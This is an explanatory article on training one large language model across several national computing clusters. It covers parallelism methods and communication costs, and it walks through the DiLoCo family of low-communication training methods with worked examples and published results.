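# Training one AI model across separate national computing clusters

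## Why is a large model usually trained in one place?

A large language model is software that has learned from examples to continue a text. Companies normally train one on a single cluster, which consists of thousands of specialised chips in one building or on one campus, joined by very fast links. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that let distant clusters train one model together while exchanging data only rarely. The best known is DiLoCo. Many states, alone or in a group, own or fund a large AI computing facility (a *national cluster*) that is too small to train a model at *frontier scale*, meaning with about as much computation as the largest runs of the same date. With these methods, several national clusters might reach that scale by training one model together in a *pooled run*.

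Splitting a training run across sites could also be a problem for regulators, because some rules and proposals count the computing power of a single facility. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that data centres with as few as 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. How practical this is depends first on how much data the chips have to send one another, and how often.

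### What the chips compute

A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random values and adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is about four characters long, according to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training.

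Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model computes a probability for each possible next token at every position in a passage. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which contains one number for each parameter, giving how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Most of the difficulty of training across distant sites comes from the gradient having as many entries as the model has parameters.

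Developers add up gradients over a batch of passages, typically one to ten million tokens according to Avesani and colleagues, and update the model once per batch.

The arithmetic is simple enough to count by hand. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, as *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, derives for a single layer: 2 FLOP to carry the error signal back to the layer before, and 2 more to get the gradient of the parameter itself. A model with N parameters and D training tokens therefore needs about

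C ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP.

The estimate became standard with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It is a little rough because it leaves out the parameters of the table that turns tokens into numbers and the computation that grows with the length of the passage. The paper treats that computation as small for the models it studied.

N also has to count only *active* parameters, those used to process a given token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made this correction for an older model, T5, which uses only half its parameters for each token. The correction is much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parameters.

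The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. This took 6 × 10²² FLOP, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for this model, far more than anyone had used to train a model when Epoch AI wrote.

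The length of a training run depends on the hardware's speed in FLOP per second and on utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. For its hypothetical run, Epoch AI assumes 3.7 million chips with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, the run would take about 100 days.

A single chip is too slow to train a large model and has too little memory to hold one. Avesani and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor would need more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

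### One step across many chips

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model. The software splits each batch among the copies, and each copy computes a gradient by running forward and backward passes on its share. An operation called all-reduce then averages the gradients and gives every copy the result. Each copy applies the same update, so all the copies are identical when the next batch starts.

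A common way to add up the gradients from several sites, meaning the clusters that take part in a run, is to arrange the sites in a ring. For a model of 100 billion parameters, the gradient is 200 GB at two bytes per value. With four sites, each site splits its gradient into four pieces of 50 GB. In each of the first three rounds, every site sends one piece to the next site, which adds its own values to it. Each site then holds one finished piece, summed across all four sites. In three more rounds, the sites pass the finished pieces around the ring until every site has all four. Each site sends six pieces, or 300 GB, per training step.

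Each of p participants sends 2 × (p − 1)/p times the size of the gradient, which approaches twice that size as p grows. Doubling the model's parameters doubles the traffic. Adding sites does not reduce the amount each one sends. Batch size does not affect it either, since the gradient has the same length whether it sums over a thousand tokens or ten million. A mixture-of-experts model needs more communication relative to computation, because computation scales with the active parameters while the exchange has to cover all of them. Epoch AI's hypothetical model would synchronise 18 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token.

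Links within a data centre are fast enough for chips to exchange data after each batch, but over long distances the exchange can take up most of the training time. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give the example of a batch that takes 4 seconds to process. If the exchange takes another second, the chips lose 20% of their time. If it takes 60 seconds, as it might over the public internet, they compute for only 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. Chips that would otherwise run at 30% of their peak speed would then average less than 2%. Good engineering can overlap part of the exchange with computation, but 4 seconds of computation can overlap with at most 4 of the 60 seconds.

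Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. The Chinese model has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 updates, each of which would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. National clusters have much faster connections, but they would need the same number of updates.

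Developers use larger batches so they can average less often, but only up to a point. Past a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra tokens improve the update less and less, and most of the additional computation is wasted. Epoch AI extrapolates from published measurements to estimate a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens for its hypothetical run. Even with batches that large, the run would need 1.8 million updates, or about one every five seconds for 100 days. DiLoCo instead lets the copies diverge for many steps before combining them.

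### Splitting the model itself

When one copy of the model is too big for one chip, developers combine data parallelism with model parallelism, which divides the model among chips that must exchange intermediate results. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its output to the next chip. Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside each layer among chips.

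Avesani and colleagues compare the traffic on a toy scale, with a model of 128 million parameters, 12 layers and eight graphics processors.

| | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 256 MB of gradients, among all copies | Once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | 50 MB forward and 50 MB back, between neighbours | Once per portion of the batch |
| Tensor parallelism | 50 MB, among all chips in the group | Four times per layer, for each portion of the batch |

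Tensor parallelism thus needs 48 exchanges, totaling 2.4 GB, to process one portion of the batch. In the forward pass, an exchange must happen every 1.5 milliseconds, and the next calculation cannot start until it finishes.

Chip makers build special links to carry data between the chips inside a server. Nvidia's NVLink gives each H100 chip 900 GB per second and each newer B200 chip 1,800 GB per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The same guide estimates that tensor parallelism over eight chips runs 10 to 30 times slower on servers that have only the ordinary internal connection. Connections between servers are much slower than those inside them, even in a first-class machine such as JUPITER, a European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), JUPITER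 joins each pair of graphics processors in a server at 300 GB per second, while each of the server's four network adapters carries 25 GB (200 gigabits) per second. So the usual advice, which *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) repeats, is to keep tensor parallelism inside one server.

Spending more on bandwidth cannot remove the signal delay between cities. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 5 milliseconds for 1,000 km. A model with 96 layers, like Meta's OPT-175B, would make 384 exchanges for each portion of the batch, so at that distance the delay alone would add almost two seconds to every portion.

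Pipeline parallelism copes better with weak connections because only neighbouring stages exchange data, and they do so less often. The startup Pluralis Research has compressed the intermediate results enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model this way over weak connections. This is still an exception, and Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether tensor and pipeline parallelism can reduce communication by amounts similar to DiLoCo.

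Large runs combine these methods in layers, with tensor parallelism within a server, pipeline parallelism between nearby servers, and data parallelism across groups of these servers. The data-parallel layer is the natural place to split a run between two sites, because each site then holds at least one whole copy of the model and the sites exchange only gradients.

A single cluster can have enough memory to train a very large model. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training takes four to ten times as much memory as the model alone. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would therefore need roughly 600 to 1,400 terabytes. JUPITER's 23,536 graphics processors have about 2,260 terabytes in total.

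### Why anyone would split a run

For companies, the main reason to split training across sites is electricity, which is harder to find for a single campus than land or permits. Epoch AI's article on power cites projections of 10-gigawatt training clusters by the end of the decade. When Epoch AI looked for American gas plants with spare capacity, the best one, in Maryland, had about 800 megawatts. Reaching 10 gigawatts on paper required linking 23 plants along 4,800 km of fibre, and Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants are unlikely to provide that much. Large sites also face long waits, since requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. Utilities hesitate to build for one giant customer that might go bankrupt.

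Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one big campus for as long as they can get one. A split run has more links that can fail and needs more complicated scheduling and recovery, and the builder must deal with several permitting regimes. A single cluster can also run any training method developed later, including one that communicates heavily. Companies do already train across sites, as Google did when it split the training of Gemini 2.5 among neighbouring buildings.

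Most of the world's AI hardware is outside the largest site. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, each with the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest site had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Some of the rest is idle for long periods, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer projects could ever obtain more than a fraction of it.

States are in a different position because they already have the clusters. JUPITER's chips are of the same generation as the H100, so the machine is equivalent to very roughly 24,000 H100s, about a thirteenth of that largest site. A government with such a machine could avoid pooling by further training a model that someone else has published, as the information company Thomson Reuters did with a Chinese one. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team never had more than 368 B200 chips and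 that the final run cost under $450,000. By the team's own tests, the resulting model competes with recent frontier models. But this approach depends on someone else continuing to do the expensive initial training and give the result away.

States could also pool money instead of clusters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led partnership of allies and companies build joint infrastructure for frontier training, on the grounds that a run may cost $10–100 billion within a decade and the cluster about ten times as much. Putting it all on one campus would avoid the communication problem entirely, but the partners would have to agree on which country hosts it and wait for it to be built. Splitting a run across existing clusters avoids both the negotiation and the wait and, as Kryś and colleagues point out, allows training data to stay in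 the country that holds it.

### Distributed or decentralised?

Terms for such runs vary. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" both for training by a company with 23 sites and for training by thousands of strangers over the internet. Kryś and colleagues distinguish the two. They call training *distributed* when it uses several distant pools of computing power under one central coordinator, as OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 did, and *decentralised* when a community contributes the pools and there is no central coordinator. They acknowledge that no project has yet fully eliminated central control.

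They also sort training runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. Grok 3 was trained by one party in one place, GPT-4.5 by one party in many places, and INTELLECT-1 by many parties in many places. The category for many parties in one place contains only a question mark, but a campus shared by allied countries would fit it.

A training run pooled by several states would differ from INTELLECT-1, although both fall in the same category. Its members would be few, large and known to one another. They could sign contracts and inspect each other's machines, whereas an open network has to rely on cryptographic proofs that anonymous contributors have done the work. Day to day, the run would look more like distributed training, with somebody deciding which data each site gets, when the sites synchronise and what happens when one drops out. In a company with many sites,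 management makes these decisions, but states would first have to agree on who makes them.

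## How does DiLoCo let distant clusters train one model?

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is a form of data parallelism in which the sites combine their copies of the model only once every few hundred steps. By then the copies differ, so most of the method concerns how to merge them without losing what each has learned.

### From phones to data centres

The idea comes from work on mobile phones, which hold text and photos that are useful for training but often too private to upload. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) left the data on the phones and sent the model to them. Each phone trains the model for a while on its own data, then a server averages the phones' models and sends out the new one. This method, federated averaging, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging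 gradients at every step.

Two years later, *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) analysed the same scheme for ordinary computing clusters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimiser, which subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. Stich proved that machines that average their models only occasionally can learn as much from each gradient as machines that average at every step. The number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, or 1,000-fold for a million steps. The proof applies to convex problems, where the error surface has a single valley, but training a language model is not a convex problem.

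*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) changed how the server merges the models. Its framework, FedOpt, treats the average change in the models as if it were a gradient and feeds it to a second optimiser. Plain averaging corresponds to the simplest choice of second optimiser.

It was unclear whether these methods would work for large models. Ortiz and colleagues reported in 2021 that local SGD lost accuracy on a large image-recognition task when 16 or more machines took part, even with as few as eight steps between exchanges. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results on language models with hundreds of steps between exchanges. They used the FedOpt template and chose a specific optimiser for each of its two levels.

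### One round of training

M is the number of sites, and H is the synchronisation interval, the number of training steps between exchanges. A round of DiLoCo goes as follows.

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ. At the beginning of the run these can be random, or they can come from a model that has already trained for a while in one place.

2. Each site takes H *inner steps* on its own data. An inner step is an ordinary training update with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. AdamW sets the size of each parameter's step using running averages of that parameter's recent gradients and of their squares.

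3. Site m subtracts the parameters it has reached, θₘ, from those it started with. The result is its *outer gradient*:

 Δₘ = θ − θₘ

4. The sites average their outer gradients:

 Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

5. A second optimiser takes one *outer step*. DiLoCo uses SGD with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying sum, u, of past outer gradients. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, write the update as

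 u ← βu + Δ

 θ ← θ − α(βu + Δ)

 where α is the outer learning rate and β the outer momentum.

6. Every site replaces its own copy with the new θ, and the next round begins.

The sites need the long-distance connection only to average their updates and receive the result. Within a site, the chips can use tensor, pipeline and data parallelism as in any other cluster. In the 2023 experiments, a server took the outer step and sent out the result. The sites can also average by all-reduce and each take the outer step themselves. They would all end up with the same model, because they would do the same arithmetic on the same numbers. A pooled run therefore does not need one country to hold a master copy.

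Each site keeps its AdamW running averages local. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising them too, which tripled the traffic without significantly improving the model. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that each site keeps these averages from one round to the next, whereas standard FedOpt resets them.

An outer gradient has one entry per parameter, so each exchange moves as much data as it would in ordinary data parallelism, but DiLoCo exchanges less often. In the earlier example with 4-second batches and 60-second exchanges, H = 500 would let the chips compute for 2,000 seconds before each exchange, keeping them busy 97% of the time instead of 6.25%.

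### An example with one parameter

Suppose two sites train a model with a single parameter, which starts at 1.00. After H inner steps, the parameter is 0.90 at the first site and 0.94 at the second. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and their mean is 0.08.

Plain averaging subtracts the 0.08 and gives 0.92, halfway between the two sites.

DiLoCo's outer step uses a learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9. Douillard and colleagues found these settings robust and kept them for all their experiments. The sum u starts at zero, so after the first round it is 0.08, and the new parameter is

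1.00 − 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.08) = 1.00 − 0.1064 = 0.8936.

This is further from the start than either site went. If the mean outer gradient is 0.08 again in the second round, u grows to 0.152 and the outer step increases from 0.106 to about 0.152. If this continues for many rounds, the outer step levels off at 0.56, seven times the mean outer gradient. If the outer gradient instead keeps switching between 0.08 and −0.08, the outer steps settle at about 0.083 in alternating directions, only slightly larger than with plain averaging. Momentum therefore amplifies movement that persists from round to round much more than movement that keeps reversing.

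### Why not simply average?

In a real run, the outer gradients contain both progress that would continue in the next round and noise from the particular passages a site happened to sample. Plain averaging treats the two the same way.

*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the theory. Momentum in effect multiplies the outer learning rate by 1/(1 − β), which accounts for the factor of seven (0.7 divided by 0.1). The paper shows that for convex problems, a large outer rate can make up for inner steps that are too small, but not for ones that are too large. When noise dominates, as it may towards the end of training, a smaller outer rate works better. In a test on a simple quadratic problem, the best outer rate fell from 1.0 to 0.1 as noise was added. DiLoCo already gets some of the effect of a smaller outer rate because its inner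 learning rate shrinks over the run, which shrinks the outer gradients too.

The theory assumes that the sites run plain SGD on the same mix of data, which is quite different from training a language model with AdamW. But Khaled and colleagues also trained language models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters, and Nesterov momentum consistently beat plain averaging in those tests. The choice of outer optimiser matters, since Douillard and colleagues had found that Adam, a close relative of AdamW, performed poorly in that role and was prone to instability.

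In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran DiLoCo with different numbers of workers and got the best result with one, which shows that the outer step helps even when there is nothing to average. The single cluster takes a few dozen ordinary steps, applies Nesterov momentum to the total change, and repeats. On a model of 300 million parameters, this matched ordinary AdamW training's final loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) in 78% of the steps. In larger runs of up to 10²³ FLOP, AdamW alone would have needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation to do as well.

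Comparisons between DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism are hard to interpret because DiLoCo both exchanges updates less often and adds an outer optimiser. The outer optimiser can improve training enough to hide a loss of quality from the rarer exchanges. A developer with one large cluster could use it and keep exchanging updates frequently, avoiding that loss. When a paper reports that DiLoCo matches data parallelism, the baseline usually did not use the outer optimiser.

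Methods other than momentum can also improve on averaging. Horoi and colleagues borrowed techniques from model merging, where developers combine several models that started from the same parent. One technique, Iso-C, adds up the sites' changes to each layer, finds the main directions of the sum and gives them all equal strength, so that a few don't dominate the rest. With eight workers and a 178-million-parameter model, Iso-C beat ordinary DiLoCo without momentum. Adding momentum helped further, and the advantage over DiLoCo grew with the number of workers.

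Strong momentum can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues derived an exact stability condition for quadratic error surfaces and tested the trends it predicts on small image classifiers and on language models of up to a billion parameters. More inner steps eventually make the outer updates more stable if each site uses large batches, but less stable if the batches are small. Averaging over more sites helps, but it divides the variance only by the number of sites, and the number of sites needed can grow exponentially with the number of inner steps. A pooled run would have perhaps five or ten sites, so it could not rely on averaging for stability. However, each site would be a large cluster, so it would use large batches.

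### The 2023 experiment

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, using C4, a public dataset of web text. Most of the results come from the 150-million-parameter model. They first trained it in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Then eight workers, each with its own data, trained it for 64,000 more steps and exchanged updates every 500 steps (H = 500). This required 128 exchanges, whereas ordinary data parallelism would have required 64,000.

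The DiLoCo paper compares the result with three alternatives that used either the same 64,000 steps or the same amount of computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Method | Exchanges | Time | Compute and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | None | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with an eightfold batch | Every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
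| DiLoCo with eight workers | Every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | None | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism with the same time and computation while communicating 500 times less. Some of its lead probably comes from the outer optimiser, which the baseline lacked. The run in the last row had the best result and used no more computation than DiLoCo. Eight workers running in parallel therefore learn less from their data than one worker would by going through all of it in sequence. This loss was even larger in the data-parallel run.

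The team tried exchanging updates every 50 to 2,000 steps and saw little benefit from doing so more often than every 500. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9% and cut traffic to a twentieth. Skipping the initial 24,000 steps of ordinary training and starting from random parameters raised perplexity by only about 0.1 points.

The team also tested data that differ from site to site, which matters if each country wants to keep its own data at home. They sorted the passages in C4 into groups of similar text and gave each worker one group, then compared this with assigning passages at random. Random data gave faster progress early on, but the two runs ended close together, at 15.02 for the sorted data and 15.08 for the random data. Because the groups can be very different sizes, the average in the sorted runs gave more weight to workers with more text.

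It is not obvious why this works, since sorting the data made the workers' outer gradients point in much less similar directions, which might be expected to make their average a poor compromise. Douillard and colleagues suggest that each worker settles into a different nearby low point of the error surface and that averaging across these points helps the model on new text, but this is a guess. The test was also fairly mild, because clusters of text within one collection of web pages have more in common than, say, Finnish court records and Japanese patents.

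The team also ran tests in which each worker's outer gradient had a 50% chance of being lost in every round. A worker whose gradient was lost continued from its own parameters, and the final perplexity rose by only 2.1% even with sorted data. In other runs, the number of workers changed halfway through. Going from four to eight gave about the same result as going from eight to four, so performance depended on the total amount of computation. These results suggest that a state could join late or leave early without ruining a run, though the models tested were small.

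Adding workers helped less and less. With sorted data, perplexity fell from 15.18 with four workers to 15.02 with eight and 14.91 with sixteen, but sixty-four workers did slightly worse than sixteen. Each worker in these runs processed its own full batch of data, so the run with sixty-four workers used eight times as much computation as the run with eight and lowered perplexity by 0.06 points. Horoi and colleagues instead divide a fixed batch among the workers, and find that adding workers then makes the model worse. A pooled run would resemble the first setup if the states used their extra chips to process more data, and the second if they used them to finish sooner.

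The largest model in the experiment had about a thousandth as many parameters as the leading models of the time. The researchers expected DiLoCo to work better at larger sizes, because averaging seems to cause less interference in larger models, but they had not tested this.

### Streaming DiLoCo

The original method leaves the connection between sites idle for hundreds of steps and then needs its full capacity at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) notes that DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H but does not reduce the peak. The sites also stop work while they wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems and also compresses the outer gradients to four bits per value.

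The first change is to divide the model's layers into fragments and synchronise each fragment on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites synchronise the first at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still gets 100 inner steps between exchanges, and the total traffic is the same, but each burst is half the size. In the main experiments, each fragment had three layers, so a 24-layer model had eight fragments and needed an eighth of the peak bandwidth.

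This is possible because an outer gradient is the difference between old and new parameters, which the software can compute for any part of the model at any time. The copies at different sites therefore never fully match, since some layers have just synchronised while others have been drifting for up to 100 steps. All the layers keep training throughout, whereas an alternative called FedPart freezes every layer except those due for the next exchange. When Douillard and colleagues tried FedPart, the final loss was 20% higher.

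The second change lets the sites train while the data travel. A site sends the outer gradient for a fragment and goes straight on with its inner steps. A fixed number of steps later, τ, it receives the average, takes the outer step from the old shared parameters, and blends the result with whatever its own copy of the fragment has become in the meantime:

new value = a × local value + (1 − a) × result of the outer step

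In the one-parameter example, suppose the sites keep training during the exchange and reach 0.88 and 0.93. The outer step still gives 0.8936. With a = 0.5, the first site moves to 0.8868 and the second to 0.9118. Each keeps half of its recent progress, but the two no longer hold the same value after synchronising. With a = 0, both would take 0.8936 and lose the steps they had made during the exchange.

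The overlap gives slow connections more time to exchange data. If an exchange takes 60 seconds for the whole model, it would take about 7.5 seconds for one of eight fragments, assuming the time depends only on the amount of data. With 4-second training steps, that exchange would finish within an overlap of two steps, so training would not have to wait for it. In tests on a model of 500 million parameters, overlaps of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The paper recommends no more than five steps, because simulations showed little further gain in computing time beyond that, and its main experiments used just one.

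With H = 30 and 1 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism and DiLoCo both reached a loss of 2.49, and Streaming DiLoCo reached 2.48. In a longer comparison on 250 billion tokens with H = 100, Streaming DiLoCo and data parallelism both reached 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1/400 as much data, partly because of compression. These results are good, but the main experiments used only two sites, which is the easiest case for averaging.

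A later attempt to reproduce the overlap without fragments failed. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter run with a five-step overlap. The researchers had checked the details with the Streaming DiLoCo team, since the published pseudocode was ambiguous in places and there was no public code. With H = 100 and the original outer settings, the loss spiked at each merge and training diverged after about 900 steps. With the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper, it diverged after about 500. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* concludes that fragments are crucial for stability as well as for lowering the peak, presumably because a late update then disturbs only a few layers at a time. Anyone who wants the overlap should probably use fragments too.

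Fragments also reduce the extra chip memory that DiLoCo needs. Ordinary training with AdamW stores three numbers per parameter: the parameter and two running averages. DiLoCo adds the last shared value and the outer momentum, which makes five, or about 66% more. Streaming DiLoCo needs the two extra numbers on the chips only for the fragment it is about to synchronise, and can keep the rest in the host computer's ordinary memory. For a model of 100 billion parameters, the Streaming DiLoCo paper estimates that the chips need about 2% more memory.

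Even with both changes, each site must take the same number of inner steps between exchanges, and the outer step must wait for every site's contribution. The overlap allows some delay, and in one test a site could receive its updates up to five steps late with little harm. But if one of four national clusters stops for an hour of repairs, the other three can train only until the next average is due, and then they must wait. Asynchronous versions of DiLoCo avoid this by letting each site train at its own speed.

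## Can clusters with different chips and schedules share a run?

Suppose one site takes 4 seconds per training step and another takes 5. With H = 500 inner steps, the first site finishes after 2,000 seconds and waits another 500 for the second, so it is idle for 20% of the run. The organisers could give the slower site smaller batches so that both finish together. That works if speeds are steady and known in advance, but not when a site breaks down or lends its chips to other users every night. National clusters differ in age, manufacturer and workload, so a pooled run would face all of these problems.

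Google published an asynchronous version of DiLoCo in April 2026, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. The paper compares the problem to the CAP theorem, which concerns databases spread over several machines. When the connection between the machines fails, the database must either let its copies of the data differ or stop answering some requests. Ordinary training keeps all copies of the model identical, so one failed chip can stop the whole run. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the copies differ so that the rest of the system can keep training.

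### Learners and a synchroniser

The method divides the chips into *learners*, each of which trains its own copy of the model on its own data. In a pooled run, each site could be one learner, or several if it is large. A learner never waits for the others. After every inner step, it sends a central *synchroniser* a short report of how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received an update.

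The synchroniser holds the shared model and the outer optimiser's momentum. Its arithmetic is simple enough for ordinary processors (CPUs), which Google chose partly because they fail less often than AI chips. The synchroniser has a central function but is split into as many parts as there are learners, and these parts average the updates among themselves. The partners in a pooled run would still have to agree on who controls it.

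As in Streaming DiLoCo, the synchroniser handles the model in fragments. In Google's experiments, it merged one of 24 fragments at every step, so each fragment was merged once every 24 steps.

1. The synchroniser waits until at least K learners have reported. K is the *quorum*, and Google usually set it to 1.

2. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for other learners. This extra time is the *grace window*.

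3. It fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported and gives the others a weight of zero.

4. It computes a weighted average of their outer gradients and takes the outer step.

5. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which have kept training in the meantime. Each learner overwrites its own version when the new one arrives.

Overwriting discards any updates a learner made to that fragment during the exchange. Streaming DiLoCo could instead blend the old and new values, but Google found that overwriting worked better with more learners, presumably because each learner's recent progress then matters less.

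The length of the grace window depends on how much the exchange can overlap with computation. In the experiments, a merge had two training steps to finish, which would be 8 seconds if each step took 4. If the first report takes 1 second to arrive and the exchange takes 3, the synchroniser can use most of the remaining 4 seconds to wait for more learners. On a slow connection, the exchange could take up all 8 seconds and leave no grace window. The organisers would then have to allow more overlap or raise K.

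### How much each site counts

A fast learner gets through more data between merges, so its changes should count for more. The synchroniser gives each learner the weight

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

where both numbers count from the learner's last update to that fragment. The second factor is the average batch size. The paper describes the formula as quantity times quality, on the view that a contribution is better if the same data went into fewer, larger steps.

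Suppose one site processes 4 million tokens per step and completes 24 steps, for 96 million tokens. A second site uses the same batch size but runs at half the speed, so it completes 12 steps and processes 48 million tokens. A third halves its batch size to keep pace with the first, and also processes 48 million tokens. When the sites' models are merged, their weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The second site therefore has twice the third's influence on the merged model, although both processed the same number of tokens. A state with a small cluster would have more influence if it ran full-size batches slowly than if it shrank them to keep pace.

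Simple averaging would also make the right outer learning rate depend on how many learners take part in a merge. Google observed that the learners' outer gradients are almost perpendicular to one another. The average of M perpendicular gradients of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so averaging 16 learners' gradients would give a result only a quarter as long as each one. Google's solution, *radial-directional averaging*, averages the lengths and directions separately and then combines them.

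With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6. Google also tried Iso-C, which Horoi and colleagues had found better than ordinary DiLoCo, but plain averaging beat it in this setting. The paper suggests that merging techniques like Iso-C suit models that have trained apart for a long time, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo merges part of the model at almost every step.

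### When a site drops out

After a short interruption, a learner continues from its slightly outdated copy of the model, and the next round of fragments brings it up to date. A learner that was interrupted for a long time needs a fresh copy, and so does a site that joins the run late.

The returning learner first connects to the synchroniser and waits for a fragment, which is marked with the current step. It then requests a copy of a healthy learner's parameters and AdamW running averages. The healthy learner keeps training, and sends the copy once it has received an update with the same marker. Until the copy arrives, the returning learner stores the updates from the synchroniser. It then applies them in order.

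The copy contains three numbers per parameter, so at two bytes per number, the copy for a model of 100 billion parameters is 600 GB. Google allows 24 steps for the recovery, to limit how outdated the copy can be. At 4 seconds per step, that leaves 96 seconds, so sending the copy would require 50 gigabits per second on top of the usual traffic. Without enough bandwidth, the other learners would eventually have to wait. Recovery can therefore need more bandwidth than normal training, although a longer synchronisation interval would give it more time.

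The synchroniser also logs which learners took part in each merge, with what weights, and when each learner failed or returned. Google can use this log to repeat a run bit for bit, even though the original depended on chance delays. Partners in a pooled run could use the log to check whose work went into the model.

### A million chips that were mostly simulated

To test the method, Google wrote a simulator in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. Each failure takes the chip's whole group, called a slice, offline for a random length of time. The simulator calculates *goodput*, the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps.

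The comparison includes two forms of ordinary data parallelism. In the non-elastic form, all the chips stop when one fails. In the elastic form, the system drops the broken slice and continues with the rest, but all the chips still pause for tens of seconds while it reorganises them. With Decoupled DiLoCo, only the affected learner pauses.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
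|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, non-elastic | 72% | 57% | 27% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 93% |

Eight learners with a total of 1.2 million chips have the same goodput as one elastic system with 150,000, because each learner has 150,000 chips. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares this 88% goodput with 27% for non-elastic training. The 58% for elastic training is the fairer comparison, because Google already uses elastic training.

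A pooled run would gain less than these headline figures suggest. Ten machines the size of JUPITER would have about 235,000 chips, and at that scale eight learners raise goodput from between 80% and 88% to about 97%. The paper also calls its failure rate aggressive, and more reliable chips would reduce the gain further. But the simulation covers only chip failures and differences in speed. It leaves out a broken synchroniser or a cut cable between countries, which might worry states more than the failure of individual chips.

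The training was real, but it used only on the order of a thousand chips. Google followed the simulated schedule of failures and shrank the batches in proportion to the chips that would have been missing. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, the same as one trained without failures. Google therefore measured how missing and outdated contributions affect the model, but calculated the goodput rather than measuring it.

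### Mixing chips of different speeds

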